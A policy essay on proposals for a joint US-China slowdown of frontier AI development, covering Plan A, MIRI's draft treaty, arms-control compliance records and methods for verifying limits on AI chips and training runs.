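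They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) noted that people have long believed a pause would give China an advantage. Employees who disagreed about that could still agree that governments should know how to arrange a slowdown before they need one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In June, OpenAI had already called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

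By one count, about 4 percent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, including nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start domestically, by making laboratories disclose more about their training and safeguards.

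Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the wording was far too mild. He argued that nobody would keep a bridge open while engineers debated whether its chance of collapsing was 2 to 20 percent or 90 percent. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but thinks the vague wording was worth accepting to get the signatures.

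A government loses little by preparing, even if its rival does nothing. But tools that only one country has developed or accepted can't support a joint slowdown, and someone would still have to decide when to use them. Amodei's September essay went further than the letter by calling for slower development now.

### Plan A: declared chips and a training pause

Some researchers have described in detail how a joint slowdown might work. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, does not consider himself an opponent of growth. He thinks people need to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

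The plan has several steps, as described in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario:

1. Each country declares its computing power, and the two governments trace almost all existing AI chips.
2. Companies everywhere stop training new models but keep running the ones they have. Kimmel gives the date for the declarations and this pause as 2029.
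3. After long negotiations, training resumes in data centers that both countries can inspect, and companies publish their training methods.
4. The two governments raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Each government would still regulate its own companies, but each would know whether the other was doing so. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared this to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would stay in constant contact while the two governments kept spying on each other. The wartime alliance shows that a democracy can work closely with a dictatorship it distrusts. But it ended soon after the defeat of their common enemy,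 so it gives less reason to expect such cooperation to last.

The plan accounts for cheating. Its writers expect the two countries to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, its secret project would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as its declared projects. The writers calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Publishing every training method would help the secret project, though, because its engineers could read them too. That is partly why the writers do not want companies to publish the models themselves.

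They also have a plan for the deal's collapse, which they call "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". During the slowdown, both countries would go on building data centers, so a new race would start with far more computing power than the old one. To prevent this, China would put its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before they could be captured. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia.

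This works only if both sets of chips are destroyed. If the Chinese chips were destroyed and the American ones survived, the United States would gain an enormous lead, so a leader who thought his own country's chips were more likely to survive would have a reason to end the deal. An American president would also have to persuade Congress to put some of the country's most valuable computers near China.

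China might accept because it is behind, and Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit it better than losing. The pause would at first preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse, but the common ceiling would later let Chinese companies catch up. Beijing would have to trust that this second stage would come. Kimmel thinks Beijing might instead see the plan as a covert way to contain China and would hesitate to offer so much transparency. The plan's writers also expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose their advantage.

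In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the plan needs no trust, arguing that each side would still have to rely on the other's declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

The writers put the chance that Plan A or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In his view, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China. If he is right, going first would set the United States back less than opponents of regulation suppose.

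### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's researchers want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could achieve much by stopping alone. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

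The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Developers could train freely up to 10²² operations. They would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not train above 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training a new model with that many would be illegal, although people could keep using R1. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

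Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move it to a monitored site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each one performed a thousand trillion useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would pass 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden violation would therefore be slow, unless someone invented a more efficient way to train. For that reason, the draft also restricts research on better chips and training methods. These restrictions would make it much more intrusive than a rule about data centers.

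An Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous consent. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run, so an official from either country could stop a company in the other from training a medium-sized model.

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation within five days or request an inspection at short notice. Sanctions could follow, and as a last resort the treaty would permit narrow cyberattacks or military strikes on a site where someone was developing superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence.

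These penalties would be easiest to use against a small country. If the Council can act only unanimously, a founding member accused of cheating could apparently block a ruling against itself. The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether to strike a nuclear power. MIRI replies that states might attack anyway if they understood the danger, and that the treaty would give them alternatives to try first, such as inspections.

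Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead and forgoing useful AI, and that inspections might leak secrets. They also see "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the risk is lower than on the present course. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet, and propose reaching the treaty in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and warn each other before large training runs. The channel agreed in September resembles one of these early steps, but neither government has accepted the treaty as the goal.

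### What the governments have answered

Trump has been willing to talk about guardrails but not about giving anyone else control over American AI. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. He gave no details and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Hindustan Times' *Only control AI needs is high IQ President*.

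He took the same position in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* pointed out that his government had just restricted foreign access to AI chips.

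Besides limiting access to Anthropic's models, Trump's government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Fortune reported. The Center for American Progress says these restrictions amount to a secret licensing system. Trump therefore seems to object to fixed rules and foreign supervision rather than to all government control. That position is compatible with Sheehan's approach but hardly with a council on which China has a veto.

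Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this means a Chinese offer to pause would remove the obstacle. The Center for American Progress considers that reading optimistic, and the texts published after the summit show no sign that Bessent tested it.

Beijing does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept a slowdown. When it accused Amodei of fearmongering, it was responding to an essay that also called for keeping chips from China. The nearest thing to a set of conditions was a post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television, around the beginning of September, which observers widely took as a signal about the coming talks. The broadcaster called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition. It also wanted the United States to show that any rules would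 bind American companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and requiring outside audits.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the condition about American companies, because it has restricted their models more than Chinese ones, several states are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. That assessment is generous, since the federal rules are secret and the audits have not begun. But the condition is reasonable, and the federal government could come closer to meeting it by publishing its rules.

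No American ally appears to have publicly backed or rejected a joint slowdown. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology but not the speed of AI development.

### What the proposals assume about China's government

None of these proposals would require China to become a democracy first. Sheehan, like MacCarthy and Schonander, mostly leaves regime type aside, because each country would act for its own reasons. Amodei sees regime type as a reason to check compliance especially carefully. Plan A and the MIRI treaty would apply the same checks to both countries, on the assumption that either might cheat. Chinese officials could accept that more easily than a special test for autocracies. But identical checks may work better in one country than in the other. For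 instance, the draft treaty promises to protect whistleblowers, and an engineer in California could probably rely on that promise more easily than one in Hangzhou.

Kimmel writes that some American policymakers see China itself as the top AI safety risk. They expect Beijing to give up very little and to use long negotiations to delay any change. This is a serious objection to a treaty, which would require the United States to restrain itself, but a much weaker objection to parallel rules, because the United States would keep its own safeguards and could leave the talks at any time.

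| Proposal | What each government would do | What it would need to know about the other | If one side defects | Role of regime type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | Regulate its own developers and share lessons | Whether officials there understand the risks | The other keeps its own rules | Limits what Americans would copy |
| Brookings technical exchange | Compare tests and safeguards for a few risks | How it tests models and reduces risks | The exchange ends, with no concessions lost | Ignored |
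| McGuire's unequal limits | Restrain AI, with tighter limits on China | What its laboratories are training | The United States has given up less than China | Not the stated reason for the limits |
| Leaders' "AI deal" | Agree on guardrails against catastrophe | How it uses computing power | No stated response | Washington reassures the party about its rule |
| Steps toward pacing | Define serious threats, discuss slowing down and publish safety research | What it considers a genuine threat | Publishing research may still be worthwhile | Gives Beijing a motive to cooperate |
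| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Develop tools for a possible slowdown | Nothing yet | A joint slowdown remains out of reach | Not mentioned |
| Plan A | Declare chips, pause training, then raise a common ceiling | Where nearly all its chips are and what they are doing | Both destroy their new data centers | Same checks for both |
| MIRI draft treaty | Ban large training runs and some research | Its chips, chip production, training and research | Inspections, sanctions and possibly force | Same checks for both, with some "authoritarian risk" |

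## Whether rivals would keep an agreement, and how to check

In a poll by a partisan group, 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an AI agreement. They may have been thinking of China's record, its rivalry with the United States or its form of government, but only the last would be a reason to distrust authoritarian states in general. Washington and Beijing have no binding limits on AI, so evidence about compliance has to come from other commitments, such as alliances and arms treaties.

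### Why a democracy might be more reliable, or less

A democratic leader who publicly breaks a promise may lose votes at the next election. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and a promise is more believable when breaking it would hurt the leader who made it. It is also harder for democracies to cheat secretly, because more people can safely expose a lie.

But elections also replace the leaders who made a promise, while an autocrat who intends to keep one may stay in office long enough to do so. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and in that time the American presidency has changed hands three times. The AI dialogue that Biden began with China lapsed after Trump replaced him.

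Autocrats can also have domestic audiences able to punish them. Nikita Khrushchev never faced a competitive election, but his colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964. The risk of removal depends on whether senior officials can act together against the leader before his security services stop them.

All of this assumes that the audience wants the leader to keep the promise, but sometimes the audience doesn't. Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal in 2016, so leaving it pleased many of his voters. Chinese officials who would punish a leader for backing down to Washington might welcome a secret AI project that broke an agreement and helped China.

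### What studies of promises have found

*Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) uses a database of Cold War events to examine cooperation between pairs of states. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more readily than mixed pairs. Leeds argues that leaders under different institutions differ in how firmly they can commit and how easily they can adjust if things go wrong. In a mixed pair, the democratic leader is tied to a policy that the autocrat can drop more easily.

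This evidence is discouraging for the United States and China, since one is a democracy and the other an autocracy. But it concerns how often such pairs cooperate, not how often they cheat. They might make few agreements and keep most of them.

Alliances allow a more direct test, because an ally either helps in a war or stays out. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid. Earlier researchers had inferred that democracies were more reliable because alliances between them last longer, but an alliance can last for decades without anyone having to fight for it. Gartzke and Gleditsch attribute democracies' worse record partly to shifting majorities, since the voters who bear the burden of a war may not share the views of those who supported the alliance.

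Changes of government seem to do less damage than that argument implies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that states were more likely to abandon an alliance when a new leader depended on different domestic groups from the previous one, but that this effect was weaker in democracies. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, argues that the United States has also been consistent, even after the changes from Obama to Trump to Biden. American AI policy has been less steady. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office, and no treaty or law prevented him from doing so.

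The word "authoritarian" also covers very different governments. Jessica Weeks, who later worked on the strike experiment with Michael Tomz, studied military threats between 1946 and 1999. If other states think a leader would be punished at home for backing down, they should be less willing to resist that leader's threats. Weeks estimated how likely targets were to respond with military action, after allowing for differences in power, distance and the issue in dispute.

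| Who made the threat | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | About 27 percent |
| Single-party state | About 27 percent |
| Military regime | About 37 percent |
| New democracy | 44 percent |
| Personalist regime | 48 percent |

In a personalist regime, the leader controls the security services and fills the top jobs, so nobody around him can punish him. Leaders of single-party states are more accountable to a party and less free to change policy suddenly. Using data on cooperation after the Cold War, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found that single-party states cooperated more than personalist ones.

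China is a single-party state, so on this evidence its commitments should be more credible than a typical dictator's. However, Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has purged many senior officials and generals. The more his colleagues owe their positions to him, the more China resembles the personalist regimes that did badly in both studies. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone.

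None of these results transfers neatly to AI. Weeks measured whether other states believed threats, which are public by nature, while a violation of an AI agreement would probably be secret. Selection is also a problem, because a leader who expects serious consequences for breaking promises will make only the ones that are easy to keep, so a good record may reflect caution in signing. Even allies don't seem to treat a democracy's word as sufficient. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* points out that Poland raised its military budget by 60 percent despite Biden's pledge to defend every inch of NATO territory.

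### Five agreements and how they failed

Arms control is closer to what an AI agreement would require, but there are too few treaties for good statistics. Five agreements involving the United States and an authoritarian government combined trust and checking in different ways.

| Agreement | Means of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program |
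| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Each side's own satellites and other intelligence | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar, and the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Inspections until 2001, plus intelligence | Washington accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019 |
| US-China pledge on commercial cybertheft, 2015 | No inspections | Thefts fell, but Washington later accused China of breaking the pledge |
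| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | International inspectors and cameras | The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best evidence for distrusting closed governments. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, then employed tens of thousands of people in a program that violated it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this explanation but had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

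The United States had a much smaller breach. The CIA kept a stock of shellfish toxin after President Nixon had ordered the government to destroy such weapons, and a Senate committee exposed this in 1975. Exposure took about five years, compared with well over a decade in the Soviet case. An open political system helped to end the breach, though it hadn't prevented it.

The Soviet Union behaved very differently under the INF Treaty, destroying 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and letting American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk. It was still a one-party state when it signed, so the treaty shows that an authoritarian government can accept intrusive inspections and keep a painful promise. But the Soviet leader had changed along with the means of checking, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from inspection.

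Russia's missile that led the United States to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty appeared after inspections had ended. American intelligence detected it anyway, and the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own, and detection evidently did not bring it back into compliance.

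In 1983 a satellite found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty prohibited, and Moscow denied the violation for six years before admitting it. The treaty nonetheless survived until the United States left, after giving the required six months' notice. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters managed to use it for disarmament, stability and military advantage. Such a treaty can attract broad support, but it is vulnerable if some supporters decide they would be better off without it. By 2001 the Bush administration wanted missile defenses that the treaty banned.

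The Iran nuclear deal is a counterexample to the usual expectation that democracies keep agreements more reliably than authoritarian states. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran, an authoritarian state with a history of hidden nuclear sites, was keeping within the main limits. The United States then left the deal after a change of government. Defenders of that decision say that Obama never put the deal to the Senate as a treaty and that its limits would have expired too soon. Both points may be fair, but neither would reassure a Chinese official considering a long pause in AI development in return for an American promise.

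The cyber pledge is the only one of the five that the United States and China made with each other alone. In September 2015 Xi and Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The American security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge. The Chinese army was reorganizing at the time, and the United States had indicted Chinese officers and was threatening sanctions. By 2018 American prosecutors were again charging hackers they linked to Chinese intelligence. The pledge may have helped for a while, but nobody can separate its effect from the threat of punishment.

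In these cases the authoritarian governments tended to cheat in secret, while the American government withdrew openly. Inspection is a remedy for secret cheating, which is worse for a rival that thinks it is safe. But inspectors can't prevent an open withdrawal, though it gives the rival some warning. Washington therefore has good reason to want inspectors, and Beijing has good reason to want commitments from Congress as well as from a president. Authoritarian states can also step back openly. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a later nuclear treaty, a year after invading Ukraine.

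Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that this kind of bookkeeping misses the main problem, which is that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. He thinks this makes meaningful arms control impossible. His argument is about what governments want, so it would apply to any state with those aims. It is also too strong, since the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the existing order more openly than China does and still destroyed its missiles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a more limited claim, that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical details of enforcement matter, and that they did not seem to be.

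### How much an inspector should see

Countries that want an agreement can still fail to find an acceptable way to check it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason that states spend so much on arms they would all be better off without. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no method does both, even governments that would keep an agreement won't make one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the monitoring of Iraq after the Gulf War, in the competition among great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

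According to the Belfer Center's seminar description for *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, information that proves compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets. An inspector who confirms a state's compliance by counting missiles in a forest also learns where to bomb them.

The INF inspectors partly solved this problem at the Votkinsk factory, which still made a permitted long-range missile that was hard to tell from a banned one inside its canister. Instead of opening every canister, the inspectors could X-ray part of it, which showed enough to identify the missile but not its whole design.

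Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model. A Chinese inspector in an American data center would need to know roughly how many AI chips it held and whether thousands of them had been used together for months on one training run. She would not need access to the model, the training data or the customers' names.

A Chinese inspector checking the size of a training run at an American data center could learn much more than its size. She could see where the power and cooling equipment was, which would help someone planning an attack, and perhaps how the company protected its network. If she read the training code to confirm that the run was small, she might take home methods worth billions of dollars. An American inspector in China would have the same opportunities, and might also find that Chinese laboratories were further behind than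 they claimed, which Beijing could consider a military secret.

A second difficulty is that data centers can serve both civilian and military purposes. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that such technologies are hardest to control when the two uses look alike and the technology is spread through both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Missiles have few civilian uses, but the same chips can serve a bank or a weapons laboratory. Inspectors therefore have to examine much more civilian activity to find a violation, and each additional inspection reveals more about the inspected country.

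Inspections also reveal more about a closed country than an open one. Newspapers, planning applications and company accounts already describe many American data centers in detail, so an inspector would add less to what China knows. American inspectors would learn more from a first visit to a Chinese site about which little is public. A closed government may therefore resist inspection even if it doesn't intend to cheat, and its refusal is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems.

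### When cheating would pay

A state considering a violation has to weigh what it would gain against the chance and cost of getting caught. In the simplest version, the threat of punishment deters cheating if

*chance of detection* × *penalty* > *gain from cheating*.

If a state would gain 10 by cheating and face a penalty of 40 if caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 25 percent for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. At a 20 percent chance, the expected penalty is only 8, so the state would still benefit from cheating until the chance rose above 25 percent. At 30 percent, the expected penalty is 12.

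Inspectors therefore don't have to be certain of finding every violation, but a potential cheater has to believe that it will be punished if caught. Five years passed between the accusation against Russia and the American withdrawal, which suggests that the response may be slow even when the suspicion is clear. The most natural penalty under an AI agreement is for the other side to resume training. That would hurt the cheater, but the punishing state might hesitate because it would also restart the race that state had wanted to avoid.

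Regime type can affect both the penalty for cheating and the chance of detection. Suppose that voters, courts and investors would add a domestic penalty of 10 if an American government broke the agreement. The total penalty would then be 50, and a detection chance above 20 percent would be enough to deter cheating. Detection might also be more likely because more people could safely report a violation. Without these domestic checks, deterring China from cheating would require better inspection or a larger foreign penalty, but a limited increase in either could be enough.

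The condition cannot be met if the gain exceeds the penalty. With a gain of 60 and a penalty of 40, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance should expect this problem, because a government with that dominance could ignore the penalty. Inspectors would then have to find the project early enough for others to stop it.

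Good chip accounting helps deter cheating by reducing what a state could gain from it. If a state could hide only 1.5 percent of its chips, the share assumed in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a secret project would advance slowly. If that slower progress cut the gain from 10 to 2, a detection chance of just over 5 percent would deter the state from cheating.

Being too suspicious also causes problems. If inspectors visited 100 honest sites and each visit had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, they would wrongly suspect about two sites in every round. The governments would need a way to resolve these cases privately before either accused the other of cheating in public, and ideally before anyone restarted a training run in response.

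### Ways to check limits on AI

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates the technical means of checking from an agreement's rules and from the institution that enforces them. Proposals for a joint slowdown differ in their rules, but most would use much the same tools for checking. A common starting point is a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors then have to account for all the computing power above that threshold. The paper covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break the rules with the processors in ordinary computers.

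| Means | What it could reveal | Readiness | In a closed society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared computing power | What a state admits to having | Possible now | Fewer outsiders could contradict a false figure |
| Chip counts | Whether known chips are where their owner says | Partly tested for export controls | Harder to compare with independent sales records |
| Site inspection | What is in a known building | Possible now, but needs many people | Works if the state grants access |
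| Hardware records | What the chips have been doing | Much of it unbuilt or untested | Depends least on openness |
| Intelligence | Sites that nobody declared | In use now | Satellites still work, but human sources face more danger |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Possible now, with legal protection | Much less reliable |

If a country declares its large data centers, inspectors can check the list against other evidence. If China declared 40 and a satellite photographed a 41st that used as much electricity as a city, Beijing would have to explain it. Without the list, Americans could only guess whether the building broke a rule.

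Chip counts start from manufacturers' and sellers' records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several ways to check that exported chips have not moved. Video inspection of data centers is relatively established and intrusive mainly during setup. A newer idea is to ask a buyer, at short notice, to send back specific chips chosen at random. A buyer who had passed those chips on could not return them. If 10 percent of a company's chips were missing, a request for ten would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, the chance would fall below 10 percent.

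Such methods could give governments practice for a broader agreement, as the paper suggests. But the US has used chip controls to hold Chinese companies back, and the Chinese government may not welcome the same checks under a new name. China also makes some of its own chips, so American sales records would miss a growing share of the chips used there.

Governments could already inspect known data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with cameras, satellite images and records of nuclear material. However, inspectors can't be everywhere or stay all the time. The paper also cites a scale of AI audits whose highest level adds surprise visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Rivals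 would probably want that level, but it is not yet feasible.

Uranium is also easier to account for than computation. Inspectors can weigh it, and enrichment leaves traces that a laboratory can detect months later. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to process customers' queries, so inspectors would need records of what it computed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent layers of checking for large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example whistleblowers. The devices could work as follows:

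1. A sealed device records the traffic between chips, because a large training run usually makes thousands of them exchange data constantly.
2. A separate sensor measures electricity use, which shows whether the chips were busier than the records suggest.
3. The company says what the chips were doing and stores the evidence in encrypted form.
4. Inspectors pick a small part of the work at random and run it again in a secure room.
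5. If the results match, they report only that the company's account was correct.

This would solve much of Coe and Vaynman's problem, since the inspectors would learn whether the company had told the truth without taking its code. But both governments have to trust the device. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in one of its chips, though Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing is unlikely to accept an American chip's report on itself, and Washington would probably reject one from a Huawei chip. Both would find it easier to accept equipment that they had designed together and could each take apart. Much of this technology has not yet been built, or has not been shown to withstand determined attempts to fool it.

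Several weak checks can make up for the lack of a perfect one. If each of the six layers independently had a 5 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 26 percent chance, just above the 25 percent needed in the example with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40. If the three layers that depend on people failed completely in a closed society, the chance would drop to 14 percent. Each of the remaining three would then need to catch about 9 percent of violations to bring the total back to 25 percent. These figures are invented, and a clever cheater might defeat several layers at once. But they show why the same treaty may need stronger technical checks in China than in the United States.

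The human checks would be hardest to replace for research. A team looking for a more efficient way to train models may need few chips and no special building, so satellites and power meters would probably not detect its work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to check limits on such research. It acknowledges that publishing the methods might help evaders and that governments could misuse them. A state that monitored every AI researcher's messages to enforce a treaty could also use that monitoring to find dissidents.

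Whistleblowers might be of some use in China. Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, came from a society at least as closed, although he had to leave it first, and by then the program had been running for more than fifteen years. An AI agreement could offer such people a safe route abroad and a way to prove their claims, but Beijing would probably call that an invitation to spy. Likewise, an engineer in California who told Chinese inspectors about a secret training run could be prosecuted unless Congress had changed the law to protect her.
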